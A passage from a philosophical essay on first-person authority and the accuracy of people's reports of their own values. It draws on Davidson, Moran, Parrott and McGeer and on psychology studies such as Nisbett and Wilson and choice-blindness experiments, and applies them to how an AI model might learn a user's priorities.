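The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained first-person authority without describing any special way of finding out about oneself. He asked instead what a hearer has to presume in order to understand a speaker at all. His argument, in a 1984 essay that *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* examines closely, uses the sentence "Wagner died happy" and runs roughly as follows:

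1. When a speaker sincerely says "Wagner died happy", she and her hearer both know that she holds the sentence true.
2. Anyone who knows that, and knows what she means by the sentence, knows what she believes.
3. The hearer has to work out what she means from evidence, and may get it wrong.
4. The speaker cannot be wrong most of the time about what she means, because then there would be nothing to interpret.
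5. So we must presume that she usually knows what she believes, but we need not presume that her hearer does.

The fourth step needs the most defence. Davidson imagines two people with no common language who must learn to communicate. The speaker can do no better than use the same sounds consistently for the same things. The hearer has only her sounds and the surrounding events as evidence, so it makes no sense for him to wonder whether she is misusing her language in general. If he can interpret her at all, her words mostly mean what she intends. Davidson thought that understanding a neighbour involves the same process. He said plainly that first-person authority is fallible and occasionally fails.

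A speaker can always state what she means by repeating her own sentence. Some readers think Davidson relies on this fact, but *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* argues that it shows very little. Someone who speaks no Spanish can correctly say that "Está lloviendo" means *está lloviendo*, without knowing that it is about rain. In *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona*, Martin Fricke similarly objects to Davidson's own argument on the grounds that people who don't misuse their words may still not know what those words mean.

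If the argument succeeds, the assistant can presume that Mara means what she seems to mean by "my children matter more to me than promotion", and that she knows she believes it. But her belief about her own mind may still be false, and the assistant most needs to know whether it is true. Kate is wrong about distrusting her mother, even though she knows what she means by "I distrust my mother" and knows that she believes it.

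The argument can reasonably be extended to everyday wants. If a man kept saying "I want tea" and kept pushing the cup away, we would start to doubt that he meant by "want" what we mean. So perhaps interpreters must also presume that people are mostly right about their everyday wants, which are numerous and quickly show in what people do. But like Coady's argument, this one does not extend to priorities, because people can keep the words "matters more" intelligible by using them about everyone else, even if they are wrong about their own priorities.

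Davidson's broader theory of interpretation is closer to a value learner's task. An interpreter can't find out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her words mean. Fricke explains that Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that he and the speaker mostly believe the same things. Davidson later added desire, and in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (2004) he held that belief, desire and meaning cannot be analysed in terms of one another. A learner that follows him has to work out what Mara's words mean, what she believes and what she values together, rather than one after another.

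The learner could explain the conflict between Mara's sentence and her working weekends in several ways. By "matter more" she may mean only that she would drop everything in an emergency. She may believe that the family would lose the house if she worked less. Or promotion may matter more to her than she says. A learner whose only rule was to make her reports come out true could always choose the first explanation, which keeps her sentence true by giving it almost no content. To trust Mara in a useful sense, the learner must interpret those words as she ordinarily means them, which it can learn from how she uses them about other people.

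Davidson's interpreter tries to make the speaker mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, observe that these aims can conflict, because sometimes an interpreter can keep a speaker rational only by attributing false beliefs to her. Both aims come from the interpreter, so they serve as normative assumptions when they help him choose between accounts of what someone values. *Davidson's Interpretations* (2015) criticises Davidson for leaving actions other than speech out of interpretation. A value learner could hardly leave them out, since Mara's calendar is a large part of its evidence.

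Fricker objects that such principles don't help a hearer who has only just met the speaker. This objection is weaker when the hearer is an assistant with years of Mara's messages. But Davidson's principle implies only that most of her beliefs are true, and her belief about her priorities could be an exception.

### Which reports each account supports

| Account | Taste | Present desire | Priority between goods | Value endorsed on reflection |
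|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | Only the enjoyment she feels now | Yes, if wanting has a feeling of its own | No | No |
| Inner sense | Yes, if the mechanism is reliable | Yes, on the same condition | Only if her mind stores a ranking | Only if her mind stores the endorsement |
| Transparency | Usually | Usually, but not on the sofa | No, since it doesn't cover preference | Yes, for what she endorses now |
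| Sartre's alternative | Yes | Yes | Weakly, through how each option strikes her | No, since she may reject what attracts her |
| Self-interpretation | Yes | Yes | To some extent, if she has considered enough evidence | To some extent |
| Davidson's presumption | Probably, if it extends to everyday wants | Probably, on the same condition | Only that she believes it | Only that she believes it |

Tastes are lasting dispositions too, but Mara has got up early hundreds of times and noticed each time whether she liked it. Transparency works better for endorsed values than for desires because considering what is worth more is a sensible way to find out what you endorse. But Mara can't use it to find out whether she would still endorse the same values after thinking longer.

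To learn Mara's priorities, the assistant has to rely mainly on her interpretation of herself, so it should ask what she bases that interpretation on. If she says that she once turned down a job in another city and felt relieved for months, her report deserves more trust than if she says that any mother would feel the same.

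## How accurate people's reports of their values are

If Mara learns her priorities mainly by interpreting herself, the assistant needs to know how well people do that. Psychologists cannot check directly what someone really values, so they have tested this by comparing people's reports with other evidence, such as the choices they made or the answers they gave earlier.

### Wrong about why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) presented the best-known evidence that people misunderstand their own choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked.

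In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. In fact, their dislike of him had made them find these traits irritating, since his accent and looks were the same in both versions.

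People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but the omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people pick a cause that seems plausible, as an outsider would, rather than observing what causes their judgments.

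All of these people were wrong about why they preferred or disliked something, but they may still have been right about what they preferred. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do, so their evidence gives the assistant little reason to doubt Mara when she says that she likes early starts or wants Saturday free. It gives more reason to doubt what she says about her priorities, because she works them out partly by explaining her own behaviour. If she tells herself that she works weekends because of her manager, she may be choosing the most plausible or most flattering cause.

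Most of these mistakes look like failures of competence, but Nisbett and Wilson admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, which would be a failure of sincerity. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This means that the experiments show that such mistakes happen but not how often. (Their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports.)

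Wilson later narrowed the conclusion. In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he said that people have privileged access to the causes of responses that the "conscious self" produces, and that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases." So if Mara thought hard about a promotion before turning it down, she can probably say why, but she is less likely to know why she goes into the office on Saturdays without really deciding to.

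### Stated weights and fitted weights

Nisbett and Wilson knew of some evidence that people can report accurately on their own judgments. When stockbrokers and clinical psychologists said how heavily they weighed each piece of information, their answers at least slightly matched how they actually made judgments. But these experts might have been reciting rules from their training. Nisbett and Wilson suggested checking whether people's reports about themselves predict their judgments any better than their beliefs about how a colleague would judge do.

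Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a similar check in five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first study, participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute when choosing, and said which shortcuts they had used, if any.

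The researchers compared these reports with a model fitted to the choices. In its fullest form, the model gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person puts on that attribute, from −1 to 1. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. If one home has the best score for size and the worst for its kitchen, and the other has the reverse, the first is worth 0.75 to her and the second 0.20. If she keeps choosing the larger home in cases like this, the fitted weight for size will be high.

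Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to choose by the full formula. The others simplified it, for instance by looking at a single attribute or giving equal weight to everything they cared about. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full formula, so their studies probably underestimated how well people knew how they made their choices.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The second study repeated the first with a new set of homes for each person. In the third, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. In the last two studies, observers saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with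 a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same set for everyone | Homes, new set for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, using only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
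| People who described their shortcuts entirely correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

This is much better than the stocking experiment would suggest, and better than specialists expected. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the senior academics were furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32.

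The comparison with observers makes it unlikely that participants were only applying common knowledge about what people want in a home or inferring their values from their own choices, because the observers could do both. Morris and colleagues think participants probably had some direct awareness of how they were choosing. They grant that people might instead have relied on memories or private theories about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home", but two findings count against that explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better than other observers.

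The row on the three heaviest attributes is the most relevant to Mara. She surely knows that her children and her career both matter more to her than a short commute, but the assistant's question is which of the two comes first. For films, the correlation among the three heaviest attributes was only 0.42. Correlations over three attributes are very noisy, but this one suggests that people are better at knowing which things matter to them than at ranking the ones that matter most.

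Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Differences in how people chose, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the personal characteristics measured, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, reliably predicted how accurate someone would be. Fricker would not let the assistant rely on Mara's assurance that she knows herself well, and this evidence suggests the assistant would learn very little from it anyway.

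These studies test people's competence at reporting their priorities between fairly small goods, under favourable conditions. Participants saw the attributes listed in tables, were instructed to notice how they were choosing, and answered questions about weights straight after the choices. They did not have to predict a future choice. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may prefer not to know about their biases or not to admit them. A choice between one's children and one's career is at least as touchy. I expect Mara's report of her priorities to be more accurate than a stranger's guess, but less accurate than her account of how she chose a flat.

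### What a good score means

When the weights a person reports match the weights fitted to her choices, she has described her choices well, but she has described her values only if her choices reflect them. Imagine a renter who cares most about quiet but keeps choosing large homes because sizes are easy to compare. She would get a high accuracy score for saying that size mattered most to her. If she said instead that quiet matters more and that the sizes distracted her, she would get a low score even though she may understand her values perfectly.

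Morris and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as lower bounds, because mistakes in fitting the model add noise. That is reasonable for how well people know how they chose, but it doesn't follow that people know their values at least that well, because every study that scores reports against choices assumes that choices show values.

The same assumption affects research on the gap between what people say and do. According to Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, psychologists have long worried that statements often fail to predict behaviour, and economists have often dismissed stated preferences in favour of what people do in markets. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer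 to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless did. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, they did not report being less afraid.

Nisbett and Wilson found five experiments of this kind for which they could learn the correlation between reports and behaviour, and it was close to zero in all five. This is weak evidence about values, because there were only five experiments and they concerned passing states, such as fear and pain, that the researchers had manipulated. The snake experiment also has two possible explanations. The participants may have become less afraid without knowing it, which would be a failure of competence about a present feeling. Or they may have been as afraid as they said, and the calm heartbeat gave them the confidence to go closer anyway. The same two explanations could apply to Mara's working weekends.

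Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 studies that relied not on choices but on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Before taking the test, participants predicted how their results would compare across five pairs of social groups, and they predicted the pattern accurately in all 17 studies. The researcher who devised the procedure ran or closely supervised every study, so independent replications would be useful. The finding suggests that people can sense gut reactions they might be embarrassed to state, so a false denial of such a reaction may be due more to insincerity than to ignorance. But this method also assumes that sorting speed shows attitudes, and a gut reaction is very different from a priority or a value that someone endorses on reflection.

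### Defending an answer one never gave

Other researchers compare people's reports with what the same people reported earlier. Hall and colleagues asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles and others concerned current disputes, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. They had used a lightly glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two of the statements after participants rated them.

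In this experiment, 69 per cent of people missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. People missed about a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) showed that the effect can last. The researchers had 140 people rate political proposals on a tablet, which then secretly moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. When they rated the same proposals a week later, their attitudes had still shifted, and much more so if the researchers had asked them to argue for the altered answers. A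 second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Researchers have since used false feedback to make American voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates (*Depolarizing American voters*) and to alter religious attitudes (*I once was blind*, three studies by McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025).

These experiments bear on values that people endorse on reflection, because agreeing with a moral principle is a way of saying that one stands by it. A person who changes her mind and then reports her new view is reporting it correctly, so the experiments may show less incompetence than they first seem to. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, came to agree with what they had written, and then said that they had thought so a week earlier. They reported their present opinion correctly and were mistaken only about what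 they used to think. On this reading, the problem is that some endorsed values change easily, so the assistant should be careful about acting on an old report.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether people are blind to the switch at all. In the study, 64 people chose between pictures, and a computer sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had picked it. Their pupils widened at these switches, a sign of surprise, whether or not they said anything. After the researchers explained the trick, participants also identified some switches they had let pass. If people notice a switch and defend the wrong picture anyway, their explanations are insincere, and choice blindness experiments are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seemed.

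This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't settle the question for moral attitudes. People's pupils can react to something they haven't consciously noticed, and someone who has just heard about the trick may claim to have spotted it. The experiment also concerned the beauty of photographs and faces, and people may not care enough about those judgments to object. Hall and colleagues gave their participants several chances to say that something had seemed wrong, and report that those who didn't object seemed surprised to learn of the reversals.

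People may also keep quiet about a switch out of deference to the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. An app with a polished record of Mara's answers probably seems quite reliable. If it shows her a priority she never stated, she may accept it. If it also asks her to explain why she holds that priority, she may come to hold it.

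### Answers that sound good

Socially desirable answering means giving the answer that makes a good impression. Someone who wants to impress other people may say what she doesn't believe, which makes her report insincere. She may also come to believe the answer because she wants to think well of herself, and that makes her less competent to report her own values. Mara has both motives for saying that her children come first.

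It is hard to tell motivated denials from ordinary ignorance. In many experiments, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the answer was always no. Nisbett and Wilson count this as evidence of poor self-knowledge, but acknowledge that people have a strong motive to deny that something so trivial affected whether they helped. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted no effect, which suggests that at least part of the error was honest.

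Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared people's reports of their values with a language model's inferences, and collected some remarks on how accurate such reports are. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day about their daily lives, mostly over several weeks. They also filled in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 57-question questionnaire, which covers 19 values such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

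The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58. On the six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the person 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17 per cent of the time and come within one point 44 per cent of the time, so the agreement is only moderate. A disagreement doesn't show whether the model or the person was wrong. The chats date from the summer of 2025, and newer models might do better.

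Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's. Fifteen preferred their own and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that she might answer more boldly if she did it again. So some of the errors came from the questionnaire rather than from mistakes about values. One participant who preferred her own chart explained that she had shown Day only small parts of herself.

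A few comments point to socially desirable answering. One participant hesitated over whether it was important that the country be "secure and stable", and asked, "Do I sound like a Republican if I say I want that?" Another thought that people give inaccurate answers to make themselves feel better, and that his wish to be rich had shown up in his chats even though he had talked himself into doing a PhD. The first remark concerns sincerity and the second mostly competence, and both are about the lasting priorities that Mara claims to report. The comments come from a few young people the researchers recruited through their own networks, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

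Yun and colleagues also found some support for taking value reports seriously. They had a model answer questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated the answers without knowing what each was based on. On the responsibilities of the wealthy, answers based only on the 19 scores from a person's own questionnaire averaged 4.85 out of 6 for sounding like that person. Answers based on the chats averaged 4.80, and those based on random values averaged 3.55. On that question, a few minutes of self-report worked about as well as weeks of conversation, though the chats did better on questions that participants wrote themselves. But the ratings are also self-reports, so someone with a flattering picture of herself would give high marks to answers that matched it.

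The model's explanations could also change what people said about themselves. One participant had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he agreed that he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the study, reports that some participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed it happening. If the assistant tells Mara why her calendar suggests that promotion comes first and she agrees, her agreement is poor evidence that the assistant was right.

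## First-person authority as commitment

All the experiments described so far test a value report against something else, such as a choice or an earlier answer. That is a fair test if Mara is reporting priorities she already has, but she may be deciding on them as she answers. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may need to discover a desire she already has, or she may still need to make up her mind. The philosopher Richard Moran starts from this difference. He thinks people have a special authority over their attitudes because they can make up their minds, however well or badly they observe themselves.

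### Making up one's mind

A person makes up her mind by considering the reasons for and against something, and she doesn't then have to check what she has concluded. In Moran's central case, as McGeer explains in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, someone who asks what she should believe and reaches an answer thereby believes it. Byrne also thinks that people learn their own minds by looking outward, but he thinks they are detecting attitudes they already have. For Moran, looking outward works because a rational person's attitudes follow her judgement about the reasons. One complaint about the outward method was that it may give Mara a new opinion instead of revealing her old one. Moran can accept this, because he thinks Mara comes to know her opinion by forming it.

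McGeer also describes Moran's thought experiment about a woman who perceives everything in her own mind without error but has no influence over any of it. If she decided that a grudge was unfair, the grudge would stay, and she would go on reporting it accurately. Moran thinks she would know her own mind the way a telepath knows someone else's. She would still be an ideal informant for a value learner, so the authority that interests Moran is different from accuracy. Most people are less accurate than she is but have some influence over their own minds, and it is not obvious why that influence should lead anyone to believe their reports.

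### Mara and the mechanic

Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, argues that it should. He asks why we defer to people about their own beliefs, desires and intentions. He takes deferring to a speaker to mean treating her word as more likely to be true than the word of others we also trust. We defer to a mechanic over a neighbour about engines because the mechanic knows more. Parrott suspects that we defer to people about their attitudes for a different reason, and he supports this with two contrasts.

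Supporting evidence affects a mechanic's diagnosis differently from a person's report of his own belief. If a customer doubts that her Subaru needs a new timing belt, the mechanic can add that 90 per cent of Subarus need one after 150,000 miles, or that everyone else in the garage agrees with him. Each addition makes his diagnosis more credible. But suppose a man says he believes that someone in his department is out to get him, and explains that his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and that he has noticed himself furtively watching his colleagues. The more evidence of this kind he cites, the less inclined we are to take his word for what he believes.

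Parrott grants that such evidence sometimes helps, as when a man concludes that he must be afraid of spiders because his heart races whenever he sees one. But he argues that if deference depended only on how well people know their attitudes, it is hard to see why extra evidence would ever hurt. Yet extra evidence can hurt other witnesses too. If a woman says she saw a robbery and cites newspaper reports to back up her story, the jury may begin to wonder whether she saw it. The reports support what she says, but they suggest that she is relying on a source anyone could consult. The man's evidence may have the same effect, so this contrast is weaker than it looks.

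It does show that the things a speaker adds to a report can support it in different ways. If the man had said that a colleague keeps cancelling his meetings behind his back, we would readily accept that he believes in the plot, even though his remark would be a reason to believe in the plot and not evidence about himself. Similarly, "they're only small once" supports Mara's report as a decision, while "I turned down a job in another city" supports it as a description. Parrott allows hearers to believe a speaker who relies on observations of herself, as long as they don't rank her word above that of others who know her equally well. The assistant can therefore treat the story about the job as evidence for Mara's report, but not as a reason to defer to her.

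Parrott's other contrast concerns whether authority can be shared. Two mechanics who know Subarus equally well deserve equal deference. But in 1963 A. J. Ayer imagined a telepath who could read a person's attitudes as accurately as the person could report them, and he held that the person would still be "the final authority" on them. Readers who find telepathy far-fetched can imagine an extremely dedicated therapist instead.

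Parrott doesn't regard these contrasts as conclusive. A defender of the usual explanation could say that people necessarily know their own attitudes better than anyone else can. That would explain why it is odd for them to cite their behaviour, and why no telepath or therapist could match them. But the evidence that people misjudge themselves makes it hard to defend the claim that they necessarily know better, and Parrott points to research suggesting that close friends and relatives are often as well placed to know.

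### The umpire's authority

Parrott's own explanation is that a person can settle her attitudes by judging what they ought to be. If she concludes that the reasons decisively favour believing something, she needs no further step to believe it. A friend may understand the reasons better, but the friend's judgement won't change her belief unless she accepts it. Parrott compares the person to a baseball umpire. Fans and computers may be better placed to tell whether a pitch is a strike, but only the umpire's judgement makes it one.

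People never make a judgement about many of their attitudes. Sydney Shoemaker gives the example of his belief that he is wearing trousers, which he can hardly imagine questioning. Parrott answers that someone with such a belief would give it up at once if he noticed that he wasn't wearing any, and that this readiness to respond to reasons is enough for authority.

To get from a speaker's authority to a hearer's right to defer, Parrott uses two premises:

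1. When a speaker who has authority over an attitude says that she has the attitude, she expresses that authority.
2. What she says is true if and only if she has the attitude.

A hearer who recognises the authority therefore understands that the speaker alone can settle whether her statement is true, and may defer to her.

Speakers express authority much as they express nervousness or disappointment, through tone or choice of words, and hearers have to learn to recognise it. An assistant that reads text would have only the words, but they often help. "My children come first" sounds like a decision, while "judging by my calendar, I must care more about work" doesn't. Parrott rejects a simpler rule, that hearers may defer to anything people say about their own attitudes unless they have a reason not to, such as learning that the speaker is relying on her behaviour. He objects that a speaker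 who merely observes herself isn't using the authority that was supposed to justify deference. That objection is fair in theory, but the rule could still be a sensible policy for the assistant if most users who talk about their values are speaking for themselves and not reporting observations.

Dorit Bar-On explains deference without this kind of authority. She thinks that someone who says she hopes for rain expresses the hope, somewhat as a groan expresses pain. Parrott objects that people can express one attitude while naming another, even if they seldom do. "I believe you're drinking too much" may express a wish that a friend would take better care of herself. Mara's sentence might similarly express guilt about last weekend, and Bar-On would then need another reason to think it true.

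### A system that predicts as well as she does

A system that has read Mara's messages for years is a more realistic rival than the telepath. Suppose it predicts her attitudes as accurately as she reports them. On yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 times in 100, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 18 times in 100, and each will be right in nine of those cases. Deferring to Mara means treating her answer as more likely to be true, and an onlooker who knows only these facts has no reason to do that. If she is still the final authority, her answer must do more than inform the onlooker.

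On some questions, a person's word is better evidence than a forecast of what she will want. Suppose Mara has been offered a job in Singapore and hasn't decided, and an assistant predicts that she will want to go. She thinks it over and decides to stay. The assistant was wrong, and nobody would say Mara made a mistake by not matching its forecast. Her word is better evidence because she has settled the matter since the forecast was made. If the assistant could read her decision the moment she made it, as Ayer's telepath could, its report would agree with hers, and nobody would have to choose between them.

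But Mara can't settle now what she put first last year. On that question she and the assistant are like the two mechanics, and the assistant's view deserves as much weight as hers.

So the telepath case doesn't show that hearers should believe a speaker over an equally accurate rival. It may seem convincing because of a different idea, that even a perfect predictor has no right to decide for the speaker. Even if the assistant were certain that Mara would come to want the Singapore post, it shouldn't accept the post on her behalf.

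### Living up to one's word

Unlike an umpire, whose call makes a pitch a strike, Mara can't make her children her priority just by announcing it. A priority includes what she does afterward, such as how she spends her Saturdays. Parrott also mentions a general who says where his troops are. This comparison fits Mara better, because the general's orders put the troops there only if they march.

McGeer bases first-person authority on this work of following through. People need to anticipate one another, which is much easier when they can rely on what others say about themselves. They therefore hold one another to these statements and learn to hold themselves to them too. On this account, when Mara says that her children come first, she considers what her priorities ought to be and commits herself to acting on them. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge" because Mara knows her priority by making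 and maintaining it.

If Mara works the following Saturday, she doesn't automatically lose her authority. She can apologise to her children, explain the deadline, change her hours or take back what she said. McGeer thinks people show their authority partly by knowing when such repairs are necessary. We owe people deference because treating them as responsible agents includes treating them as able to recognise when repairs are needed and make them. Others may still challenge Mara by pointing to her overall pattern of behaviour, but they should also be able to explain how she came to be wrong about herself.

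Dismissing Mara's word may be disrespectful, but that alone doesn't make what she says likely to be true. Moran's separate theory of what a speaker offers when she tells someone something bears more directly on whether respect can be a reason for belief. McGeer's account also gives a more ordinary reason to believe Mara, which is that people who feel bound by what they say about themselves tend to make it true.

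Moran and McGeer disagree about how much effort is compatible with this authority. Moran thinks that someone who uses training, drugs or friends' help to produce a desire in herself is passive towards the result, even though she brought it about. McGeer replies that someone can reach a conclusion without fully living by it. A new pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance, yet need a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot to keep her doing so under stress.

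Her main examples come from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The clergyman Farebrother secretly loves Mary Garth but has resolved to help young Fred Vincy marry her. When Fred starts gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let Fred ruin his chances. He warns Fred and confesses the temptation, because he thinks telling Fred is the best way to secure his own resolution. He behaves admirably while distrusting his own will. The banker Bulstrode has no such doubts. He is convinced that God has chosen him for a special purpose, and he concludes that whatever he wants serves God's cause. He still thinks himself righteous when he deals in stolen goods and knowingly lets a servant mishandle the care of a sick enemy.

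Mara may have installed the app for a reason like Farebrother's, because she knows she gives in at work and wants something to hold her to her resolution. Or, like Bulstrode, she may decide every Friday that another day at the office is really for the children. Sometimes she would be right, since weekend shifts may pay for their school, and this makes the excuse easy to accept. She would type the same sentence in either case, so the assistant has to see whether she ever treats a lost Saturday as a lapse.

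### What judgement cannot settle

Mara cannot decide to like early starts. She might conclude that she ought to enjoy them and still hate the alarm. Parrott excludes sensations from his account for a similar reason, and accepts that our trust in reports of pain needs some other explanation. He includes desires, and Moran holds that wanting a martini commits a person to the view that drinking one would be good in some way. But a smoker may crave another cigarette while seeing nothing good about it, and we still believe her report of the craving. Bortolotti, in *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, applies the idea of authority as commitment mainly to attitudes that people are prepared to defend with reasons, such as opinions, intentions and reason-based desires.

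The commitment account is therefore weakest for tastes and cravings, which people can report well just by noticing them, and strongest for values that Mara endorses on reflection, because she settles what she endorses by reflecting. Her priority between her children and promotion falls in between, because she can decide which ought to come first but then has to keep to that decision.

Lawlor (2003), in *Elusive reasons*, argues that people can author an attitude and still lack authority when they report it. Bortolotti describes the studies behind this argument. In one from 1980, researchers asked people who had been dating for a few months why they were with their partners, and led some to answer "I date X because…" and others "I date X in order to…". People who gave the more instrumental answers rated the relationship less favourably and tended not to predict living together or marrying.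 They didn't seem to realise that the wording had influenced them. In a 1993 study without this manipulation, people's attitudes shifted after they listed reasons for the state of their relationship. In an earlier study with a follow-up interview, people made better predictions about the relationship if nobody had asked them for reasons.

These people endorsed their attitudes for what they presumably took to be their best reasons, so they authored those attitudes in Moran's sense. Lawlor denies that they had authority, because the attitudes were unstable and unlikely to match how they would later treat their partners. On her view, what people say about their attitudes is authoritative partly because it reliably expresses the attitudes that govern their further choices.

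Bortolotti replies that people can report an attitude correctly even if they reasoned badly or soon change their minds. If a loaded question persuades someone that her relationship is doomed, she does now believe it. To show that she lacks authority, Lawlor would have to show that she was wrong about what she thought then. This defends reports of present opinions well, but it works less well for priorities, which are supposed to last. If Mara puts her children first only until the next interesting project appears, she was wrong to call them her priority, even if she was sincere. The assistant needs to know what will govern her later choices, so on priorities it should side with Lawlor.

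### A description or an undertaking

Mara's sentence can both describe her and commit her to a standard for her own conduct. If she was only describing herself, working on a Saturday may be evidence that she was wrong, but if she was committing to put her children first, she may have been sincere and then failed. A learner should therefore expect different things from her in the two cases.

| | Mara describes a priority she already has | Mara undertakes to put her children first |
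|---|---|---|
| Her Saturdays last year | Mostly at home, unless something got in the way | Perhaps mostly at work |
| Her Saturdays next year | Much like last year's | More of them at home, with lapses |
| What she does after a lapse | She may conclude that she misjudged herself | She explains, apologises or makes up for it |
| What she thinks if the app blocks out her Saturdays | She may find it unnecessary | She should welcome the help |

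Suppose she worked 40 of the last 50 Saturdays. An assistant that treated her sentence purely as a description would have to doubt it or explain away those 40 Saturdays. If she has just made a resolution, her record is only weak evidence that she is insincere, but the assistant would be naive to predict that she will stay at home every Saturday. It should start from 40 and adjust for how well she has kept similar resolutions. If she has usually managed to cut a habit by half, it should expect her to work about 20 of the next 50 Saturdays.

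The assistant can check some of that record in Mara's calendar, so it can test her reliability about undertakings more easily than her reliability about priorities. The record shows whether she follows through, but not what she values, because a learner could still read every lapse as her true preference. If the assistant takes her undertaking as its guide, it will attribute the Saturdays at home to her values and many of the Saturdays at work to her planner. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The commitment account supports adopting it because Mara has to live by the priority and answer for it. This reason no longer applies if she never regrets a missed Saturday, never tries to change and shrugs when her children complain, because then she hasn't committed herself to anything.

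The assistant should also keep its forecasts separate from its plans. If it books meetings on 20 Saturdays because it expects her to work 20 Saturdays, it will help her fail. If she says next spring that promotion will come first for a year, the assistant can record that her priorities have changed without concluding that her earlier report was false.

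## Assurance, respect and the duty to believe

When Mara tells the assistant that her children come first, she may be giving it her word as well as describing herself or making a resolution. People who give their word expect to be believed, and often mind when they aren't. Some philosophers think that giving one's word is itself a reason for the hearer to believe. If they are right, the assistant has a reason to believe Mara even though it doesn't know her track record.

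### Giving one's word

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing what she says. If you know that a man always says the opposite of the truth, you can learn a lot from him without believing him. Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

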